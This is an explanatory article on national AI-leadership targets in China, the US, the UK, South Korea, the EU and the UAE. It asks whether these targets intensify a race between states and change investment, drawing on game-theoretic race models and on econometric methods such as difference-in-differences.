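# National AI-leadership targets: whether they intensify a race between states, and whether they change investment

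## What national AI-leadership targets say and what they are meant to do

A national AI-leadership target is a government's public statement that its country will lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) or rank among the leaders. Some governments set a target year, and some add money or new rules. China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) each announced a target in 2017, and the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the European Union have since published their own. These targets may push rival states into a race that leaves less time for making AI systems safe, and they may change how much governments and companies spend on AI.

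A statement needs only an ambition to count as a leadership target, but it may also come with money and rules. The ambition is the claim about rank, such as "first by 2030" or "among the top three". The money is any sum or instruction to spend that the government attaches to the ambition. The rules are the laws, standards and regulatory changes that the government makes or promises in the target's name, whether they loosen or tighten controls on AI.

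Governments often announce these parts together, so their effects need to be separated. Suppose a government declares that its country will lead in AI, opens a subsidy fund and repeals a testing requirement, all in one week. If investment then rises and testing falls, the fund and the repeal are the obvious explanations, and the declaration may have had no effect.

### China: a dated climb to first place

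China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, with goals for three target years. DigiChina, a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy, produced the English version, *Full Translation* (2017).

| Year | Standing | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels; industry in the international "first echelon" | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
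| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications; "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

The sums in RMB are the size that the State Council wanted the industry to reach, not a budget, and a country could hit them with very little public money. The plan is vague about funding. The State Council told officials to make full use of existing finances, steer private capital towards AI and leave the market the dominant role in allocating resources, but it gave no total for public spending. The rules include tax relief for AI firms, but also a supervision system meant to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable".

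The State Council presented the plan as a response to the major developed countries, which it said had already made AI a strategy for competitiveness and national security. It also conceded that China lagged those countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. On paper, then, this was a plan to catch up, although the goal for 2030 drew the attention abroad.

China's newer plans put more weight on using AI than on ranking first. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 call for intelligent devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, call for fully carrying out AI Plus and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. That phrase is competitive,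 but it concerns applications, and neither document sets a year by which China should rank first.

### The United States: from leadership to dominance

American targets are meant to keep a lead rather than gain one. In the 2019 executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump stated that the United States was already the world leader in AI research and deployment, and he made it policy to "sustain and enhance" that position. The order sets no deadline for achieving leadership because it claims the country already has it.

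Trump did not name a sum either. He told the heads of research agencies to treat AI as a priority, to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization" and to report each year which programmes the priority covered. He also asked agencies to reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting safety, security, civil liberties and privacy. He gave the national standards institute, NIST, 180 days to plan for technical standards. The order mentions "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries" without naming China.

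Six years later, Trump used stronger language. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed three days into his second term, set out to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance". Again he attached no money. The order dealt mainly with rules. It directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. It also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

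The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In it, the White House compares this race to the space race, insists that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world and promises to remove "onerous regulation". The plan also recommends more government testing of models, along with research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), on controlling AI systems and on making them robust against attack. Since one document can contain both racing language and safety work, the language alone is weak evidence about how much care a government or its companies will take.

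Trump has continued to restate the aim. The White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats it, and a June White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), pairs staying "the global leader in AI innovation" with stronger cyber defence of government systems. This repetition makes it harder to tell when the American target began to have an effect, if it had one.

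### Targets short of first place

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", though it also describes the country as an AI superpower already. Its more specific goals are to make more discoveries and exploit them better, to achieve the highest growth from AI, and to build "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world".

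The largest sum in the opening chapters of Britain's strategy is an AI Sector Deal of nearly £1 billion. The deal dates from April 2018, more than three years before the strategy, so it cannot be a result of it. Ministers said the strategy would "signal to the world" that Britain intended to regulate in a way that favours innovation. They also promised to work with national security officials and researchers to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

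South Korea's target is the most specific about rank. On 26 September 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol opened a presidential committee on AI and declared that the country would become one of the "top three AI powerhouses", according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). The deadline was 2027. According to *Korea sets goal to become one of top three AI leaders*, a news report reposted on the portal Daum, Yoon listed the current leaders as the United States, China, Singapore, France, the United Kingdom and Korea, and gave a figure of 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) for planned investment in a national computing centre. Yoon's office described the centre as a joint public and private investment, so some of the money may be private.

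Yoon wanted to loosen copyright and privacy restrictions that hindered innovation. But the government was also founding an AI safety agency and pressing parliament for a comprehensive AI law, so the regulatory news service MLex titled its summary of the package *South Korea to set up AI safety institute by November* (2024).

South Korea kept the top-three aim after Yoon's presidency ended. Under his successor, Lee Jae-myung, a new strategy committee approved an action plan in February 2026 with 99 tasks for ministries and 326 policy recommendations, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026). The plan adds a narrower goal of first place by 2030 in "physical AI", which runs robots, vehicles and factory machines. Unlike most targets, the plan also has a legal basis. Digital Today's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global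 top three* describes it as a statutory plan under the country's AI Basic Act.

In its early months, such a plan mostly produces more planning. The committee's own list of first-year achievements, in Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026), consists largely of sector strategies, roadmaps, guidelines and consultative bodies. The more tangible items include incentives, effective in March 2027, for building data centres outside the capital region.

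The measure used in Korea's targets has also changed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies, records a separate Korean strategy that aimed for third place in digital competitiveness by 2030. Third in digital competitiveness, third in AI technology and first in physical AI are different goals, and a government could meet one while missing the others.

The EU's target is softer in wording but has a larger headline sum. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), issued on 9 April, declared the Union "committed and determined to become a global leader" in AI, rather than *the* leader. The Commission's summary of the plan listed €200 billion to boost AI development and €20 billion for up to five very large computing sites. How much of such money governments actually spend has to be checked in their accounts.

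The UAE announced its AI vision in October 2017, three months after China's plan. The *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* sets the goal of being "one of the leading nations in AI by 2031". The OECD's record of the strategy lists building a reputation as a destination for AI as the first objective. This objective is aimed at investors and skilled migrants, and it would make sense even if no rival government read the strategy.

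The targets therefore have several intended audiences. The Korean committee assigns tasks to ministries, the Emirati and British governments try to attract investment and talent, and the American orders direct agencies. None of these governments presents its target as a way to frighten competitors, but the Chinese, British, Korean and American texts all cite other countries' efforts as a reason to hurry. Those efforts may be a real motive, but an official would also cite them to win support for a policy already chosen for domestic reasons.

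### Two causal chains

The worry about racing and the hope for investment rest on different sequences of events.

The racing chain starts when officials in a rival state notice a target and see it as a threat. In response, they speed up their country's AI effort, perhaps by raising budgets or lifting restrictions on developers. This reduces the safety margin, meaning the time, testing and restraint that a developer or state allows before building or releasing a more capable system. If the first state sees the acceleration and speeds up in turn, the result is a race dynamic, in which each state speeds up because it believes a rival is doing so.

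This definition depends on what each state believes about the other. Two states that misread each other's plans are in a race dynamic, even if neither had meant to accelerate. If their AI spending rises together because chips have improved, that is not a race dynamic.

A leadership target may not lead other states to speed up and cut their safety margins. Foreign officials may dismiss it as talk for domestic voters, or they may already be moving as fast as they can. They may also speed up without cutting the safety margin, by hiring more engineers and buying more computing power while testing as carefully as before. Whatever other states do, a government may reduce the safety margin at home by dropping safety rules in the name of leadership, as critics fear American deregulation will do.

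A target is meant to raise domestic investment by giving ministries a reason, or an order, to move money towards AI. Companies then expect subsidies, public contracts or friendlier rules and raise their own spending. Either step can fail. A finance ministry can ignore a target that has no budget attached, and companies may already have made their plans. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) observed that Chinese technology giants had put great effort and money into AI well before the government set its targets. The 2017 plan can at most have added to what those firms were already doing.

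A target can intensify a race between states without changing investment, and the reverse is also possible. The American order of January 2025 announced a policy of dominance but no funding, so it could alarm officials in Beijing without any change in investment. Korea's 2 trillion won for a computing centre could add capacity while giving Washington or Beijing little cause for fear, since Korea was aiming for third place. Evidence that a target raised spending is therefore not evidence of racing, and a target that left budgets unchanged may still have done harm abroad. Investment can also intensify a race, because a rival may find new laboratories and data centres more alarming than a declaration.

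Common shocks complicate both cases, because a single event can affect announcements and spending at the same time. The usual example is the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave ministers a reason to publish strategies and companies a reason to invest. Announcements and spending would have risen together even if neither had influenced the other.

China's plan came out amid similar excitement. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a surge of private investment and showmanship alongside officials' new interest in the technology. Yoon's committee held its first meeting in the Seoul hotel where the computer program AlphaGo had played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a match that both executives and ministers could watch.

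## Formal models: when a leadership target would make a race more dangerous

Whether a leadership target reduces safety depends largely on how rivals respond to it. Game theorists study these responses with formal models of technology races. They assign numbers to how much each side values each outcome, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

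None of the main models includes a leadership target, but they include quantities that a target might change, such as the size of the leader's advantage or how much each side minds losing. They can show how a change in one of those quantities would affect safety, but only outside evidence can show whether a real target caused that change.

### The leader's advantage and the fear of losing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

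Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. The follower compares two payoffs:

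- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- If it overtakes, it wins with safety just under s − Δ, so it expects just under s − Δ.

The second team gains by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader would lose the race if it set its safety level s above Δ/e, and would add risk for no benefit if it set s lower. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses s = min(1, Δ/e). Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, explaining that the second team's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk.

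The advantage Δ has the same units as safety, so an advantage of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain by abandoning every precaution. The table starts from Δ = 0.2 and shows how safety would change if a target changed Δ, e or both.

| What the target does | Δ | e | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Makes losing seem twice as bad | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
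| Discourages the follower, so the gap doubles | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| Does both | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Spurs the follower on, so the gap halves | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |

The same announcement could therefore make the race much safer or much more dangerous. Only the ratio of the gap (Δ) to enmity (e) matters, so a target improves safety if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. A plan to catch up, like China's in 2017, narrows the gap if it works. A policy of staying ahead, like the American one, could widen the gap, but it could also raise enmity by convincing the follower that losing would be disastrous.

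Greater enmity raises the risk on average across capability gaps, not just at one chosen gap. If both capabilities are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of about 35% when enmity (e) is 0.4 and 59% when it is 0.8.

The model is less informative about discouragement, because capability is fixed before the teams make any choice and one team cannot persuade another to give up. The rows with a wider gap show only what would follow if a target could discourage a rival.

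A target could also bring another country into the race. When teams know one another's capabilities, adding a team always raises the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. But only first place has any value in this model, so it doesn't fit South Korea, whose government evidently thought third place worth aiming for.

### Rivals that fall behind

The safest row of the table relies on the discouragement effect, in which a follower that sees little chance of winning stops competing. The idea comes from economic models of patent races. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces it to work from the 1980s in which firms watch each other's progress and respond.

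But a follower may also gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. Unlike the follower in the earlier model, a state with inferior technology can still win by luck.

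A wider gap can then make the race either safer or more dangerous. A state that is very far behind waits, because its crude technology would probably fail even if it cut corners. A state that is behind but still capable may deploy at once, since waiting would probably mean defeat. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance with a better-understood and safer version. A race with a gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the follower's cruder technology works reasonably well, but less dangerous when enmity is low or that technology works poorly.

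This undermines the hopeful row of the table. A leadership target that widens the gap improves safety if the follower gives up. If the follower is hostile and still has a decent chance of winning, the target might push it to gamble, and the leader might then deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their result as general advice to widen or narrow gaps between great powers. Only enmity has a consistent effect in their results, in that it never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

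Safety research can also make a disaster more likely in their model. In one example with fairly low enmity, the states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17%. When the risk is between 17% and 20%, there is also an equilibrium in which the follower holds back. Research that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because a follower that had been holding back would now deploy. Large improvements still help, and so do small ones when both sides would deploy anyway. But a government that funds safety research as part of a leadership plan cannot assume that the research makes up for the added competition.

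Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. An Unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

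The experimenters had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum setback risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and this held across the statistical models they tried. The evidence for an effect of being behind was weaker. In the fullest analysis the effect was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move.

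These later findings need a new experiment to confirm them. The players were also individuals risking their own payoffs, whereas a government must deal with advisers, voters and laboratories. Still, the strongest result fits the definition of a race dynamic, because players took risks in response to a rival's action.

### How decisive and how long the race is

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also defines a state's net performance as its capability minus its safety, but assumes that better performance only makes victory more likely, to a degree set by a parameter called decisiveness, m. A state that leads its rival by 0.2 in net performance wins about 55% of the time when m is 1 and about 88% when m is 10. As m rises without limit, the leader's safety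 approaches min(1, Δ/e), the result in the earlier model, which is therefore the extreme case of this one.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that the winner depends more on performance and less on luck. A state gains little by cutting precautions if luck largely decides who wins, but it is strongly tempted to cut them if slightly better performance would settle the outcome.

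A leadership target might change what states believe about m without changing the technology. The White House's talk of a race for "global dominance" implies that there will be a single winner and that small advantages matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about fast and certain progress could raise risk in this way. They also suggest extending the model to states that disagree about m. A state that thought its rival saw the race as decisive might cut corners itself, even if it did not share that view.

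In the model, safety falls further if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state's precautions then reduce its own performance, while its rival shares the benefit. Even a state that strongly fears a disaster lowers its safety when its rival fears one less. A careless government's target could therefore affect how a careful government behaves.

The danger also depends on how long the race lasts. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. The developers earn a small benefit at each step and a large prize at the end. Those who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. When the prize is close, speed matters most and unsafe developers take over unless a setback is very likely. Safe developers do better in a longer race, where the regular earnings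 matter more.

For the short race, Han and colleagues calculate when developers would be better off if they all acted safely, and when they would actually do so. In their model, v is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one, and p is the probability of a setback.

If everyone skips precautions, everyone moves v times as fast but loses the winnings with probability p. Developers as a group therefore do better with precautions when v(1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently when p exceeds 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so careful behaviour spreads only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v).

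With v = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two, developers would all gain from taking precautions but don't take them, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they take precautions even without regulation. Below 33%, regulation reduces their payoffs overall. That conclusion counts only the developers' payoffs, and people outside the race may judge regulation differently.

A target with a near date could make a long race seem like a short one. Companies that expected steady earnings from AI products for decades might start to act as if they were competing for a single prize a few years away. A government could also raise v by making it more rewarding to skip precautions. If v rose from 1.5 to 2, the upper threshold would rise from 78% to 83%, and a setback risk of 80% would no longer keep developers careful.

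### When a rival should believe a target

A target can affect enmity, the gap or the expected length of a race only if it changes somebody's beliefs. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, isn't bound by it, and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can inform a listener when both sides want the listener to know the truth, but it is much less useful when the speaker has a reason to mislead. A government that hopes to discourage competitors would claim to be strong whether it was or not, so a rival should give the claim little weight.

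A costly signal is an action that a bluffer would find too expensive to copy. Suppose that convincing a rival is worth 5 to any government and that a computing centre costs 8. A government that is serious about AI would get 6 worth of use from the centre, so it would pay a net cost of 2 for a benefit of 5. A bluffer would get no use from the centre and would pay the full 8 for the same benefit. A rival that sees the centre being built can therefore conclude that the government is serious about AI. If the centre cost only 4, a bluffer would build one too, and the rival would learn nothing from seeing it.

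Most leadership targets are weak signals when governments announce them. China gave up little in 2017 by saying it would lead the world by 2030, and a government can abandon an investment target at any time before it spends the money. Completed data centres and signed contracts are harder to fake. A public deadline may embarrass the officials who miss it, which makes the promise somewhat more credible, but if the deadline is thirteen years away, other officials will usually be responsible for meeting it.

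Admissions of weakness tend to be more believable than boasts. When China's State Council conceded that the country lagged in high-end chips, it was not trying to scare off competitors. But a government that wanted to make its rivals complacent would also have a reason to play down its strength.

A rival that believes a target may still do the opposite of what was intended. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped that the United States would think itself far behind and give way, but it rushed to build missiles instead. By 1961, when the Americans learned that their estimates had been wrong, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The boast was not the only cause, since the US Air Force had made its own inflated estimates of Soviet progress.

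The launch of Sputnik in the same month was a costly signal, because nobody could fake a satellite in orbit. It showed that the two countries were close in capability, and President Eisenhower, who had not been treating speed as a priority, began to do so. The first American satellite followed four months later. The Soviet Union thus set off one race with an unsupported claim and another with a real demonstration. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show how the mechanism could work but do not test it.

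In the model, good information can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close together cut precautions sharply. In one simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Ignorance is safest in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams, enmity (e) at 0.8 and capabilities spread from 0 to 1, the risk of disaster is about 38% if neither team knows even its own capability, 63% if each team knows only its own, and 59% if both teams know both capabilities.

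The effect of a declaration also depends on what states want to do when their rivals show restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between states this way. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, which plays a role similar to enmity. States then reduce safety to the lowest workable level. But the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, and without that harm a state has no reason to hold back. A leadership target would change little in a prisoner's dilemma, because every state would already be racing.

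In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and races only if it expects the other to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that several recent writers see the AI contest this way, because a race raises the risk of both a great-power war and a loss of control over AI. If one government declares that it intends to dominate, a rival that would have held back might conclude that restraint is pointless and start racing.

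*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues, without a formal model, that American determination to win could provoke a race that China does not yet seem intent on running. This warning is strongest if the trust dilemma is the right description and Chinese leaders take American declarations as evidence of what the United States will do.

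### Objections about finish lines and laboratories

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, observes that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races and that AI development need not take that form. Companies release one system after another, competitors catch up, and a country can profit from AI without being first. If there is no final prize, it is unclear what the follower in Armstrong and colleagues' model would gain by overtaking the leader, and the formula min(1, Δ/e) is no longer justified.

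Stafford and colleagues partly answer this objection. In their basic model, a state that learns enough can deploy the technology without risk, which gives both sides a reason to wait. They also try a version in which the technology never becomes completely safe, and get largely similar results. But the race still ends when one state deploys successfully, and they accept that a race that continued until the follower gave up would work differently.

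Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no finish line. At every moment, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Each earns continuing profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than full-speed development. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

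Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they develop at full speed, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast. If both firms slow down to match it, their profits grow by 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's equations imply that both firms prefer slowing down together once racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. They may still race, because each firm could earn more by pulling ahead while the other waits.

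Both firms race if the danger is low, and permanent racing is not an equilibrium if it is high. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A public promise to dominate could shift expectations towards racing, and a believable promise to slow down could shift them towards restraint, even if neither changed the technology or the money available.

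Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its latest system, it can build an advantage before its rival notices, and the longer the rival takes to notice, the greater the temptation to abandon restraint. A target that led a government to classify its laboratories' progress could therefore weaken restraint, even if no rival saw the target itself as a threat.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the players in their model are firms. This raises the other main objection, which is that presidents and ministers announce leadership targets, while laboratories decide how long to test a system before releasing it. A model in which "China" or "the United States" picks a level of safety leaves out the companies, their investors and the regulators. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025),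 which models a symmetric race between two players, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that decide how to divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Governments affect risk by changing the firms' incentives, for example by regulating their resources, encouraging mergers or entering the market with a cautious public project. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms raises both the speed of development and the risk of catastrophe. A target that led a government to divide a fixed amount of computing power among several national champions could therefore raise the risk even if no foreign state responded.

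A government might instead give every firm more resources. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can make that AI either safer or more dangerous when it arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below a certain size.

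## Why an announcement's effect is hard to separate from its causes

AI spending often rises after a government announces a leadership target, but it might have risen anyway. The announcement effect is the change that the announcement itself causes, apart from any money, rules or events that came with it. To measure this effect, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the announcement.

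Suppose a country spends 50 billion a year on AI when its government announces a target, and 80 billion two years later. If spending would have reached 78 billion without the target, the announcement caused only 2 billion of the 30 billion rise. No accounts record the 78 billion, so every study has to estimate it.

### Other reasons for spending to rise

A ministry that wants an early success may set an AI target because local AI firms are already growing fast, and those firms would probably have kept growing without the target. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) review research on government efforts to shift an economy towards chosen activities and find this kind of selection in successful programmes. During the space race, for example, NASA directed its spending to places that had specialised in space technology before Sputnik.

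A government may also choose an industry because it is struggling, as Japan did when it supported declining sectors alongside new ones. This makes a useful policy look like a failure. Suppose a country's software industry grows by 8% a year without subsidies, and its chip industry would grow by 4%. If the government subsidises chips and the chip industry's growth rises to 7%, the subsidy has worked, but chips are still growing more slowly than software.

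Now suppose the chip industry would have grown by 9% without help, but the government gave subsidies to political friends who wasted them, and growth fell to 7%. The published figures would be the same in both cases. Juhász and colleagues prove this more generally with a simple model. A government that corrects market failures and one that rewards favourites can produce the same link between subsidies and growth, so a researcher who sees only which industries got help and how fast they grew can't tell the two apart.

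An event such as the release of ChatGPT can also prompt both a government announcement and new investment, making it look as if the announcement caused the investment. A cloud company might order more chips a few months after a minister publishes an AI strategy, but only because its customers want chatbots.

Companies may also change their spending before the announcement. If a chip designer hears in March that the government will publish an AI plan in July, it may buy equipment in April to be ready. A study that compares spending before and after July would then miss part of the plan's effect. But if the designer expects the plan to include a subsidy, it may postpone a purchase from April to August, and the study would count the delayed purchase as new investment.

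An announcement's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the money and rules that come with it, such as South Korea's national computing centre. Juhász and colleagues describe a similar problem in Chinese shipbuilding, where the government used several kinds of subsidy and later switched to consolidating the industry. A leadership target without a budget is meant to shape companies' expectations, and Juhász and colleagues say policies of this kind may be among the hardest to measure.

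Relabelling can raise reported spending when actual spending has not changed. It means counting existing or already planned spending as AI spending after a target is announced. A university's weather computer, for instance, might become "national AI infrastructure" because researchers sometimes train models on it. Additionality is the part of reported spending that would not have happened without the policy. Suppose a ministry reports 100 million in AI spending in the year after a target:

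| Where the money came from | Amount |
|---|---|
| Existing computing programmes under a new name | 60 million |
| A data centre that the ministry had already planned | 15 million |
| Projects that exist only because of a new AI fund | 20 million |
| Projects that exist only because of the target | 5 million |

The first two rows are relabelled money. The policy as a whole produced 25 million of additional investment, of which 5 million is due to the announcement. A good auditor might identify the 75 million that was relabelled, but would have more trouble dividing the remaining 25 million between the fund and the target, because the officials who approved the projects knew about both.

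Finally, a target can affect companies that it doesn't cover. If a favoured AI laboratory orders servers from an ordinary electronics firm, that firm's investment rises too. If the laboratory instead hires away the firm's best engineers, the firm may cancel a project. In both cases, researchers can no longer use the firm's investment to show what would have happened without the target.

### Comparing targeted and untargeted firms

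The most common way to estimate the missing figure is to use a group that the policy did not cover. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a targeted group with the change in an untargeted group over the same period. In this invented example, the figures are average AI investment per firm, in millions:

| | Year of the target | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted firms | 10 | 16 | 6 |
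| Untargeted firms | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Estimated effect | | | 2 |

Investment rose by 6 at the targeted firms and by 4 at the untargeted firms. Under the method's assumption that the targeted firms would also have raised their investment by 4 without the target, the target's estimated effect is 2. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the effect at 6.

Comparing places that adopted a policy with places that did not can overturn an apparently obvious conclusion about its effect. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for American states that began to allow one spouse to obtain a divorce without the other's consent. The national divorce rate rose from about three per thousand people in the late 1960s to over five by 1980, but divorce also rose in states that kept their old laws. The basic comparison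 gives an average effect of −0.22 per thousand, too small to distinguish from zero. The year-by-year estimates show divorces rising in the first years after a reform and later falling below the level they would otherwise have reached. An average over many years can therefore hide a short-lived response, and the same might happen with an AI target that companies take seriously for only a year or two.

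The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Suppose that the targeted firms were already increasing their investment by 3 a year, and the untargeted firms by 2. Two years before the target, the targeted firms would have been at 4 and the untargeted firms at 6. Both would have been at 10 in the year of the target, and two years later they would have reached 16 and 14 even without the policy. The targeted firms' faster growth, 1 a year for two years, would account for the whole estimate of 2, so the announcement effect would be 0.

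The estimated effect also depends on whether the study measures growth in money or in percentages. If targeted firms go from 100 to 140 while smaller untargeted firms go from 10 to 14, the estimated effect is 36 in money but 0 in percentage terms, because both groups grew by 40%. As Abadie and colleagues point out, groups whose trends are parallel in one measure generally won't be parallel in the other. This is a serious problem for AI, where a government may favour a few technology giants with no untargeted equivalent of similar size.

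Spillovers also distort the comparison. If the untargeted firms would have reached only 13 without orders from the targeted ones, the true effect on the targeted firms is 3, not the estimated 2. If the untargeted firms would have reached 15 but lost engineers to the targeted ones, the true effect is 1. *Three's a crowd* (2026) finds the same difficulty in Italy's special economic zones. Some industries outside the scheme, such as construction and transport, probably gained from the investment that the zones attracted, which makes them less reliable as a comparison group. Juhász and colleagues describe an even larger spillover from Japan's Technopolis programme, which offered tax breaks for high-tech manufacturing outside the big cities. Among firms with plants both inside and outside the chosen areas, the employment response was over six times larger at the plants outside.

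Difference-in-differences is best at removing the effects of common shocks, but only if they affect both groups equally. The release of ChatGPT gave a company that trains language models far more reason to invest than it gave a tractor maker, so comparing the two would include part of ChatGPT's effect in the estimated effect of any AI target announced in early 2023.

### Checking for earlier trends

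Researchers usually look at the years before a policy to see whether the groups they are comparing were already diverging. A gap in those years is a warning, which could mean either that the groups were following different trends or that firms heard about the policy and acted early.

A hidden trend can distort an estimate even when no gap is visible. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth found 70 articles in three leading economics journals that plotted effects before and after an event, and re-analysed the 12 that met his criteria. He calculated how large a hidden trend could be if the usual test would catch it only half the time. In the worst case, such a trend produced an error larger than the effect the article reported. A range that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 24% of the time.

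The error can even be larger in studies that pass the test. Researchers often measure every other year against the year just before the policy. Suppose targeted firms' spending has been growing faster than other firms', but is unusually low in that baseline year. The earlier rise then looks flatter, so the study passes the test, while the rise after the policy looks steeper. In most of the articles Roth examined, the error was larger among simulated results that passed the test than among all simulated results.

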